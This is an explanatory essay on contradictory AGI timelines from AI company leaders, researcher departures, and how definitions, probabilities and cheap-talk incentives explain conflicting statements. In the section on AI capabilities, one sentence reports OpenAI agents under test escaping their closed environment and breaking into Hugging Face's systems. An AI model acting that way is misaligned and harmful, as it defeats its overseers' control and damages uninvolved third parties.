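# Contradictory AGI timelines from AI company leaders, and what researchers' departures show

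## What AI leaders have said about AGI, and who has left their companies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will exist, ideally given as a set of probabilities by date.

Many public AGI timelines come from four men whose companies are trying to build it. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research director, runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, heads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

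Over the past two years, these leaders have variously said that AGI has already arrived, will arrive by Christmas, is five to ten years away, or is hardly worth defining. They disagree even though they see unreleased systems and internal results that outsiders do not, which should make their estimates unusually well informed. Some observers have therefore looked for evidence in departures from these companies. One group argues that nobody would leave shortly before such an achievement, so AGI must be far away. Another takes resignations as a sign that insiders have seen something alarming, so AGI must be close.

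### The statements

Altman has spoken most often, and his remarks are the hardest to reconcile. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TIME reported that the company was already turning to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Teasers from OpenAI employees then fed rumours that the company had already built AGI, and two weeks after the post Altman told enthusiasts to lower their expectations, according to Fortune (2025).

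In August 2025, CNBC asked Altman whether the new GPT-5 model brought AGI any closer, and he answered that the term was not very useful (reprinted in Newsio, 2025). Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, contrasted that answer with the confidence expressed in January. But Altman also told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot (Fortune, 2025). In a December interview for the Big Technology podcast, he went further and suggested that AI might already have passed the point of AGI (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*). Windows Central reported the remark as a claim that OpenAI may have achieved AGI.

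Early the next year, Altman told Richard Nieva of Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to Techmeme's *A profile of Sam Altman, who says "we basically have built AGI"*. He also conceded that actually building AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", as quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. By July, according to Fortune (2026), he was saying on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI progress outruns people's ability to follow it.

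Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, interviewed OpenAI's leaders for TIME in August. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) singled out Altman's forecast that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. "Welcome to the AGI era," he said, as quoted in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Altman was less definite in mid-September. When an interviewer put OpenAI's usual definition to him, he accepted it but warned against "getting too hung up" on whether a system meets it exactly, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

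Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is better than Nobel laureates in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he gave 2026 as the earliest likely year for it but said it could take much longer. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported both this prediction and a far more cautious one from Hassabis, who thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. Hassabis said the gaps included continuous learning, learning from only a few examples, and long-term memory.

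Hassabis has shortened his estimate several times since. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), traces the changes from April to October. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* also reports the last of these estimates, which he gave to The Wall Street Journal. Musk said in both 2024 and 2026 that AI smarter than any individual person was a year or two away.

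| Date | Speaker | Statement | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | Interview with the investor Nicolai Tangen |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer | His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| January 2025 | Altman | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | His blog, quoted by TIME |
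| August 2025 | Altman | AGI is "not a super useful term" | CNBC interview, reprinted by Newsio |
| December 2025 | Altman | AGI "kinda went whooshing by" | Podcast with Kantrowitz, quoted by Windows Central |
| January 2026 | Amodei | "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years | Davos, reported by Kahn |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI; 50% chance within the decade; "five to 10 years" | Davos, reported by Kahn |
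| January 2026 | Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest | Davos |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | AGI very likely within five years | Interview, reported by 澎湃新闻 |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | Three to five years, give or take one | Stanford business school, reported by 澎湃新闻 |
| August 2026 | Altman | OpenAI will declare AGI internally by December 2026 | Interview with Heath, reported by Latent Space |
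| September 2026 | Altman | "Extremely capable models" matter more than the exact definition | Interview with Fortune |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | The Wall Street Journal, reported by 澎湃新闻 |

### Disagreement between leaders, and within one leader

The table shows two problems that need different explanations. The first is that the leaders disagree with each other at the same moment. Amodei and Hassabis appeared together at Davos in January 2026. Both run companies that build large language models, systems trained on huge amounts of text, and each could study the other's released products. Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level research within two years meant by January 2028, while Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years meant between 2031 and 2036. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had just left Meta, said that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence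 and that the field needed a different approach.

That gap has since narrowed. Hassabis's estimate of two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029, which is one or two years later than Amodei's date. His earlier estimate was three to eight years later. Hassabis counts a system as AGI only if it has every cognitive ability that people have, so the two men are forecasting slightly different things, and their dates could differ even if they agreed on the pace of progress.

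The other problem is a leader who disagrees with his own earlier statements. Here Hassabis and Altman make a useful comparison, because both have changed what they say and only one of them has left a puzzle. If Hassabis had learned nothing between January and October, the passage of nine months alone would have turned "five to 10 years" into roughly four to nine. He said two to three. That is a real revision, and a large one, but he told the Journal openly that he was moving his timeline closer, and each step went in the same direction. A forecaster who takes in new evidence ought to look something like this. (A forecaster swept along by the mood of his industry might look the same, and the dates alone cannot tell the two apart.)

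If AGI is a single event, no one date fits all of Altman's remarks. In December 2025 he placed it in the past. In February 2026 he said it had basically happened, then days later said it had not and would require several breakthroughs. In August he put it up to four months ahead. New evidence cannot move an event from the past into the future, so in at least one of these statements he used the word differently, did not mean it literally, or had changed his mind about whether earlier systems qualified. His retraction to Forbes shows that he does sometimes speak of AGI without meaning it literally. Brockman, OpenAI's president, also disagreed with him, announcing in early September that he believed AGI had arrived, when Altman had just set the milestone for the end of the year.

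### What AI can do as of December 2026

AI systems already surpass people in some kinds of work. Leading models now act as agents, carrying out tasks in ordinary software rather than only advising people. Axios reports that OpenAI's list of tasks for Astra includes laying out a printed circuit board, building a 3D city scene and filling in a draft tax return from a wage statement. Astra also helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. An unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar Millennium Prize, and Altman told Fortune he had not expected this so soon. AI models also found serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman said he expected many more such discoveries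 because people had barely begun to look. In *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026), he said that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that much more capable ones were coming soon. Control has not kept pace with these capabilities, and in July OpenAI agents under test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Use in the wider economy has also lagged. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Altman expected a rapid shake-up of the software industry. In August 2026 he admitted that he had underestimated how slowly companies and people change their habits, and that he still handles email by copying and pasting, according to *Sam Altman最新访谈：AI瓶颈正从模型智能转向人类行为惯性* (2026), an account of the interview by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

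### Who has left

The first main wave of departures was at OpenAI in 2024. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member, left in February, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, announced their departures in May. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers* (Burga, 2024) reports that a group of current and former employees of the two companies published a letter in June warning of the dangers of advanced AI. John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, all announced their departures on 25 September. Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness, followed in October, Lilian Weng, a vice president for safety research,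 in November, and Alec Radford, a lead author of the first GPT papers, in December. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. The second wave, in 2026, involved several companies. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, left OpenAI in January. In February, resignations were announced by Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, and Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of xAI. *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* (ZN.UA) reports that more executives had left OpenAI by the time of Altman's August forecast.

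### How much one statement should count

A leader's remark and a researcher's resignation can both be weighed as evidence using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, a listener might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a certain leader really believes AGI is near. She thinks a leader who believes it would say "soon" 80% of the time, and one who doesn't would say it 60% of the time, since that leader may still want to impress investors or attract staff. If the leader says "soon", the likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.6, or 4/3.

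Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells her to multiply her starting odds by that ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio = 1/1 × 4/3 = 4/3

Odds of 4 to 3 are a probability of 4/7, or about 57%. Counting people gives the same result. Suppose 100 of 200 leaders are believers, and 80 believers and 60 non-believers say "soon". Then 80 of the 140 who say it, or 57%, are believers. A confident statement from one of the best-informed people in the world has raised her estimate by seven percentage points, because he would quite likely have said it even if he didn't believe it.

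With the same figures, she learns more when a leader declines to say "soon". A believer declines 20% of the time and a non-believer 40%, so the ratio is one half, and her estimate drops from 50% to 33%. A statement against the speaker's apparent interest usually carries more information than one in line with it, but a listener first has to work out what that interest is.

It is easy to overrate repeated statements as evidence. Two independent statements, each with a ratio of 4/3, would together give 16/9 and bring her estimate to 64%. But when one leader gives the same answer in two interviews in the same month, whatever led him to say it the first time probably led him to say it the second, so the repeat adds almost no evidence. Statements from different leaders aren't fully independent either, because the leaders compete for the same investors and watch the same product launches.

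So far the listener has learned only about the leader's belief, which can be sincere but wrong. Suppose that a leader would believe AGI is near 70% of the time if it were near and 40% of the time if it were not, and that what he says depends only on what he believes. He would then say "soon" 74% of the time when AGI is near (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) and 68% of the time when it is not (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6). Hearing "soon" would therefore raise her estimate of the probability that AGI is near from 50% to only 52%.

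These percentages are all made up for illustration, and a listener who trusts a particular leader more can use a wider gap between them, which will shift her estimate more. For a resignation, she needs to estimate how likely this person would be to leave at this time if AGI were near, and how likely if it were far off. If the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1, and she should stay at 50% however famous the person is.

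## How differing definitions and probabilities make honest statements conflict

People can honestly give different dates for AGI because they use the term for different systems. The same person can also honestly give different dates in different interviews by citing dates with different probabilities from a single forecast. If these differences explained every conflict among the leaders' statements, a listener would not need to suspect anyone of exaggerating.

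### The definitions

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this standard, a system could qualify while failing at many things people can do, as long as those things have little economic value. OpenAI does not specify whether the systems must outperform the typical worker or the best one, or whether "work" includes physical work. Nursing, building and cooking are economically valuable, so a strict reading requires capable robots, while a looser one requires only desk work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a shorter definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work.

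Amodei has been far more specific about powerful AI. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, repeats the list that he first gave in 2024. Powerful AI:

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels
- can use every tool available to a person working remotely, including video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans
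- can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification where necessary
- has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer
- can run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed
- can divide those copies among unrelated tasks or have them collaborate

Hassabis wants a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, "and I mean all", as Kahn quotes him, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a test he has proposed. Researchers would give an AI all the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether, without hints, it could work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and his explanation of the photoelectric effect.

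OpenAI's definition, read loosely, is probably the easiest of the three to meet, since a system can outperform most office workers without doing work worthy of a Nobel Prize. The other two can't be ranked, because a system could meet either one without meeting the other. A single system that matched one person in every ability, at human speed, would satisfy Hassabis's definition but fall short of powerful AI. Millions of brilliant digital researchers might count as powerful AI even if they couldn't learn to handle a robot arm as deftly as a person uses a screwdriver, but they wouldn't meet Hassabis's definition, which includes robotics. The definitions alone therefore don't determine which of the two men should give the earlier date.

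Lists of predictions tend to hide such differences. In the round-up by 程, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, is asked in September 2026 how many years away AGI is and answers, "I think it's now". He then adds that the chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like Nvidia on their own is still zero. The same round-up includes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that superintelligence is another five to ten years away. Huang and Hinton seem to disagree, but both could be right because they are talking about different things.

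### Four events that "AGI arrives" can name

Even people who agree on a definition of AGI can disagree about the date, because they may have different events in mind. People say AGI arrives when a company finishes training a system that meets the definition, when the company releases it, when businesses across the economy adopt it, or when scientists use it to make discoveries that change medicine or physics. Years could pass between the earliest of these events and the latest.

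Companies usually release a model soon after training it, but not always. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety testing after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it then gave the model to a limited group of organisations first. Altman's August forecast was about the earliest event of all, declaring AGI internally.

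Diffusion, the spread of a capability through the economy, may take much longer. Amodei has said both that AI could surpass everyone within one to two years and that it will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. At Davos he admitted that these numbers "don't seem to line up" and explained the difference by the lag between a capability and its use. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that large companies adopt a new product many months later than small start-ups because they have to put it through legal, security and compliance reviews, justify the cost to managers, and plan a roll-out to thousands of developers. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly, and gives the delay as his reason for buying computing power cautiously.

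Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do the job. He argued that an AI can read a company's entire message history in minutes, and that an employer who has found a good one can simply copy it. It should therefore be easier to bring in than a new employee, and companies hire new employees all the time. If he is right, slow adoption is a sign that AGI has not arrived. Amodei accepts a similar argument for the most extreme case. He said that if a "country of geniuses", his shorthand for powerful AI, already existed, everyone in Washington would know about it. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," he added. That same month, Altman told Forbes that OpenAI basically had built it.

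Scientific change could take longest. Amodei compares the creation of powerful AI to a starting gun, after which researchers still have to discover a cure, manufacturers to produce it and regulators to approve it. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach the public, he said, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. A leader who expects AGI next year and another who expects it to transform medicine in the late 2030s may be predicting the same events.

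### One forecast, several summaries

People rarely give a full set of probabilities in an interview. The invented figures in this table show what a forecaster might believe in December 2026, using one fixed definition of AGI.

| By the end of | Probability that AGI exists | What she can honestly say |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | "It could come next year" |
| 2030 | 50% | "Probably around 2030" |
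| 2036 | 90% | "Almost certain within ten years" |

Three interviewers could report 2027, 2030 and 2036, and all would have quoted her correctly. "Probably around 2030" is the loosest of the three summaries. She thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist by then, but she gives only a 25% chance that it arrives in 2028, 2029 or 2030, or about 8% for each year if she spreads it evenly.

Her dates will also move even if she does not change her mind. If 2027 ends without AGI and she learns nothing else, she removes the 25% she had given to an early arrival and rescales the remaining 75%. Her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 becomes 25/75, or 33%, and by the end of 2036 it becomes 65/75, or 87%. Her new midpoint is the date with half of the remaining 75 points, or 37.5, before it. The years 2028 to 2030 account for 25 points. The next six years hold 40, so the other 12.5 take a little under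 two years to accumulate. Her midpoint has moved from the end of 2030 to late 2032. She has only applied the rules of probability to a forecast in which 2027 was always unlikely, though critics will say that she keeps postponing AGI.

Amodei similarly gave Patel different odds for different time spans. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He subtracted 5% for shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and another 5% for tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in the interview he raised the figure to "99%, 95%". He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three. That means even odds by early 2028 or early 2029, and at least 90% by early 2036. Repeating only the hunch makes him seem to predict AGI within a year or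 two, though he considered a longer wait just as likely.

In the same conversation, Amodei said he had "very high conviction" that it would happen "within a few years". That contradicts his estimate of even odds if "a few" means three, but is consistent with it if "a few" means about five.

People often drop Amodei's hedges when they retell his views. In his January essay he assumed "a decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few, and he explicitly denied that it was definitely coming in one to two. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) turned this into a "strong belief" that the world would face it "within a year or two". Kahn reported from Davos that Amodei expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year. In the session with Hassabis, he said "we might be six to 12 months away" from models doing most or perhaps all of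 what software engineers do, though he may have been blunter elsewhere in Davos. He also told Patel that engineers would not necessarily lose their jobs even if AI did all of their present tasks, because they could move to higher-level work.

Amodei's own statements also conflict. He told Patel that in his 2024 essay he had said "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", but he had written that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer.

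The most consequential change of wording came in March 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for advice on its plan for AI. Anthropic (2025) replied that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a post about the submission, Anthropic wrote instead that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", a period that has now begun. The invented forecaster in the table could honestly sign the submission's sentence but not the post's, because expecting powerful AI by early 2027 means thinking it more likely than not by then. Anthropic was more certain still in the submission's introduction, writing that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

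A forecaster who put the probability at 60% by spring 2027 and 95% by January 2029 could believe all three sentences. But the post attributes its prediction to Amodei's 2024 essay, which was much less definite, and eleven months later Amodei was still giving only even odds for early 2028 or early 2029. Others at Anthropic may have been more confident than their chief executive, but careless drafting seems more likely. The definition had also become a little easier to meet. For the White House, Anthropic listed four properties, leaving out the millions of copies and the superhuman speed, and asked for abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel winners, whereas Amodei had required AI to be smarter than them. An easier definition does justify an earlier date, but Anthropic did not present it as a different definition.

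### What Amodei and Hassabis disagreed about at Davos

Amodei and Hassabis answered the same questions in a January 2026 conversation, which makes it a good test of how much these distinctions can explain. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked whether they stood by their forecasts from the year before. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei, who had said 2026 or 2027, didn't think this would turn out to be "that far off". Hassabis, who had given a 50% chance by the end of the decade, said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". He later described that timeline as five to ten years, while Amodei said AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer.

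These ranges make the gap look larger than it was, because they come from different parts of the two forecasts. If Hassabis thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, his range of five to ten years started near his midpoint and extended into the later half of his forecast. Amodei's range of one to two years ended near his own midpoint. Based on the hunch Amodei gave Patel the following month, the midpoints were about two to three years apart, while the ranges were four years apart at their near ends and eight at their far ends.

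Differing definitions explain some of the remaining disagreement. Hassabis said that he counts working robots as part of AGI and that physical hardware may limit how fast AI can improve itself. Without robots, his date would presumably have been earlier, though he didn't say by how much. His requirement that AGI be creative explains less of the disagreement. He wants AI that can come up with a new question or theory as well as solve existing problems, and he called this "much much harder". But scientists win Nobel Prizes for original discoveries, so AI that is smarter than Nobel winners would have to do much the same. The two men therefore set a similar standard for creativity and disagree about how soon AI will meet it.

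Even if Amodei and Hassabis had both forecast the same thing, an AI that does the computer-based work of a Nobel-winning scientist, they would still have disagreed about whether AI can automate its own development. Amodei expects models that are good at coding and AI research to help build better models, which then speed up the next round. He told Patel that coding models were making the whole process perhaps 15% to 20% faster, up from about 5% six months before. At Davos, he said that chip manufacturing and training time will slow this loop, but he found it "very hard" to see how it could take longer than a few years. He traced his disagreement with Hassabis to "how fast you close the loop on coding".

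Hassabis could see this working in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In chemistry or physics, someone may have to run an experiment to check a prediction. For such subjects, he said, "you may need AGI itself" to close the loop. That is a serious objection to Amodei's route, since a process can't produce AGI if it needs AGI to start. Amodei answers that models trained on problems with checkable answers are already getting better at other problems too, so he has only a small doubt about the rest.

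They also disagreed about whether AI still lacks some basic ability. Hassabis thought "one or two missing ingredients" might remain. He suggested continual learning, which would let a model keep learning skills while it works, and world models, which represent how the physical world behaves. Amodei thinks existing methods may be enough. A model can already learn temporarily from the text it is given, which can run to about a million tokens (pieces of words) and would take a person days or weeks to read. He also thinks researchers have a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

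Patel argued against this from his own experience. He still hires people for tasks such as finding the best clips in a transcript. Models do this at about a seven out of ten level and don't improve with his feedback the way an employee does over months. Amodei replied that programmers rarely complain that a model is new to their project, because it can read all the code. But code, as Patel pointed out, is a written record of most of what a newcomer needs to learn, and few other jobs have one. Rapid progress in programming is therefore weak evidence that continual learning is unnecessary elsewhere.

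At the end of the session, Amodei and Hassabis agreed that the thing to watch over the next year was AI systems building AI systems. Axios reports that by September OpenAI had, for the first time, used other models in a significant role to supervise the training of Astra. When Hassabis shortened his estimate in October, he kept the same definition of AGI, according to 澎湃新闻. In January he had emphasised missing ideas as an obstacle, but in April he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. 澎湃新闻 also gives progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, as one of the reasons for his new estimate. The two men's dates have converged while their definitions still differ, so a good part of their disagreement in January must have been about the pace of progress.

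### When a speaker changes the definition

Amodei and Hassabis have each openly stated a definition and roughly kept to it, which is harder to say of OpenAI's leaders. In early 2023 the company wrote that AGI could "elevate humanity". In late 2024 Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less", which Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, took as a lowering of the standard. A charitable reading is that Altman meant only the moment when a company first has such a system, with the economic and scientific effects to follow. That reading makes the statements consistent, but it moves the benefits for which OpenAI said it was building AGI to a later stage.

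Company leaders can have an innocent reason to stop using the term AGI. When Altman questioned its usefulness in August 2025, he argued that rapid progress had made AGI harder to define, according to the CNBC report reprinted by Newsio. When OpenAI published its charter in 2018, every definition described something equally remote. Today's systems surpass experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so one definition may be met years before another. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that Altman wrote new principles for the company in April that put less weight on a future AGI.

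Five months later, OpenAI used the term at a product launch, which was strange if it had stopped being useful. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the September briefing at which Brockman presented Astra. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that Brockman was treating it as a marketing term. Because Brockman didn't define AGI, nobody can hold the company to the announcement or defend it by pointing to a difference in definitions.

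A listener can reconcile almost any two conflicting statements by inventing a definition of AGI for each. Altman's remark in December 2025 that AGI had gone "whooshing by" fits his later forecast of an internal declaration by December 2026 if he meant "generally smarter than humans" the first time and the charter's definition the second. He may have meant that, but being able to reconcile the statements this way is no evidence that he did. The charitable explanation is much more convincing when the speaker has committed to a definition beforehand, as Amodei did with his list in 2024. Altman has had the charter's definition available since 2018, but in September 2026 he was still unwilling to apply it strictly.

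## Incentives to exaggerate or play down when talk is free

Definitions and probabilities don't explain all of the conflicts between timelines. Some of the rest may come from what a leader stands to gain by each answer. A leader who tells an interviewer that AGI is two years away gives up nothing by saying so and isn't bound by it, and nobody can check whether he believes it. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk.

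Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that talk can be informative even when it is free, because people act on what they hear and their actions affect the speaker. They imagine an employer with a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. An AI leader is usually somewhere between these two cases. He may want people to think AGI is closer than he believes it is, but he doesn't want them to expect it next week.

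### How much a biased speaker can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows what a speaker can convey in such a case. In the simplest version of the model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, which here can stand for the probability that a leader privately gives to AGI by the end of 2030. The listener starts by treating every value as equally likely, so her initial estimate is 0.5, and she wants to get as close as possible to the leader's real figure. The leader wants her estimate to be higher than his real figure by a fixed amount, the bias b, which they both know, and he wants it neither above nor below that target.

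Suppose b is 0.1. If she took a leader's numbers at face value, he would say 0.6 when his real figure was 0.5. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would say 0.7 and she would have to subtract more, so exact numbers can't stay credible.

Vaguer words can. Let him choose between "soon" and "not soon", and say "soon" whenever his real figure is above some cutoff c. When she hears "not soon", she knows the truth lies between 0 and c and guesses the middle, c/2. When she hears "soon", she guesses (1 + c)/2. A leader exactly at the cutoff must find the two words equally good, or the cutoff would shift. He wants her estimate to be c + b, so that target has to lie halfway between her two guesses:

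c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = 1/4 + c/2

c = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and her two guesses are 0.15 and 0.65. A leader whose real figure is 0.2 would like her to believe 0.3. His only way to exaggerate is to say "soon", which would put her guess 0.35 above that target. "Not soon" puts it only 0.15 below, so he says that instead.

Adding a third phrase, such as "fairly soon", doesn't help at this level of bias. In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives the general rule that each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With b = 0.1, the second range would be 0.4 longer than the lowest and the third 0.8 longer. Those extra lengths add up to 1.2, but the whole scale is only 1 long. With b = 0.05, three ranges fit. With only two phrases, the cutoff falls as b grows and reaches zero at b = 1/4. Beyond that, even a leader who gave AGI no chance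 would say "soon", so the listener would learn nothing from the word.

The cutoff also makes "soon" less precise than "not soon". "Soon" covers every probability from 30% to 100%, so leaders at 35% and 95% both use it, while "not soon" covers only those below 30%. In *Cheap Talk*, a Stanford lecture on company disclosures, Smith notes the general result that a firm that wants to look good gives more precise information when it is doing badly.

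In the model, a listener can ignore everything the speaker says. If she treats his words as meaningless, he has no reason to make them informative, and neither has a reason to change. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but think it absurd as a description of people who share a language. Real listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" To answer that about an AI leader, a listener needs to know the size and direction of his bias, which the model assumes she knows. Farrell and Rabin also note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts.

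### Two audiences at once

Under the same formula, a leader can contradict himself without changing his mind. Suppose he wants investors' estimate to be 0.1 higher than his real figure, and a nervous public's estimate to be 0.1 lower. For the public, b is −0.1 and the cutoff rises from 0.3 to 0.7. If his real figure is 0.5, he tells investors "soon" and the public "not soon". Both audiences know which way he leans, so investors correctly conclude that his figure is above 0.3, and the public correctly concludes that it is below 0.7. Someone who hears both statements can narrow it to between 0.3 and 0.7. If he had said "soon" to both audiences, that person could have concluded that it was above 0.7.

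This works only if neither audience hears what the other is told, and a remark to investors can reach regulators within hours. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied what happens when both audiences hear the same words. In their model, the speaker knows which of two things is true, and each audience acts on what it believes. The invented figures below show how much a leader gains when an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. A negative figure means the leader would rather the audience believed the opposite.

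| What is true | Investors | Regulators | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| AGI is far off | −2 | +3 | +1 |

In private, the company leader would tell investors that AGI was near even if it was far off, because the truth would reduce his payoff by 2, and he would tell regulators that it was far off even if it was near. Neither can trust what he says in private. In public he has to tell both the same thing, and telling the truth benefits him whether AGI is near or far off, so both can believe him. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their own examples include a politician courting liberals and conservatives, and a firm that wants a high credit rating from one audience and low wage demands from another.

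The result depends on the two temptations being similar in size. If the regulators' figure for "near" were −4 instead of −1, the top row would add up to −1. He would then tell everyone that AGI was far off whether or not it was, and nobody would learn anything from what he said.

A second audience can also stop a speaker from being honest with the first. Suppose the company leader wants his safety staff to know the truth so that they can prepare, and gains 1 if they do, whether AGI is near or far. In private, they can trust what he tells them. With investors in the room, admitting that AGI is far off gains him 1 but loses him 2, so he says "near" either way and his staff learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and they suggest that public negotiations between heads of state would turn into posturing for the same reason.

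Later research supports the main results. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) extends Farrell and Gibbons's comparison of public and private talk from two possible truths to a range of them, as in *Strategic Information Transmission*. It finds that a speaker may be able to convey something in public even when he could convey nothing to one or both listeners in private. In a laboratory test, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, adding a second audience changed communication as the theory predicts, and most departures from the theory shrank as players gained experience.

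A public interview can therefore be better evidence of a leader's beliefs than a private pitch, but only if he cares about listeners other than investors. If his company needs tens of billions of dollars from investors in the next year, he may care so much more about them than about anyone else that the other listeners have no effect on what he says.

### Which way each audience pulls

Company leaders have an incentive to say AGI is coming soon, since a company that spends heavily on ever larger models has to persuade investors that the reward is big and not too distant. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, a critical study from the Open University of Catalonia, notes that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 with the explicit aim of pursuing AGI. It was then the largest funding round ever held by a private technology start-up.

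Yet that August, after the rocky launch of GPT-5, Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Briefly's *Suddenly, Silicon Valley Is Lowering AI Expectations* suggests that he was trying to distance OpenAI from a possible bubble. So even a remark that seems to go against a speaker's interest may serve it. If investors are about to become choosier, the head of the best-known AI company has something to gain by warning them about the market in general.

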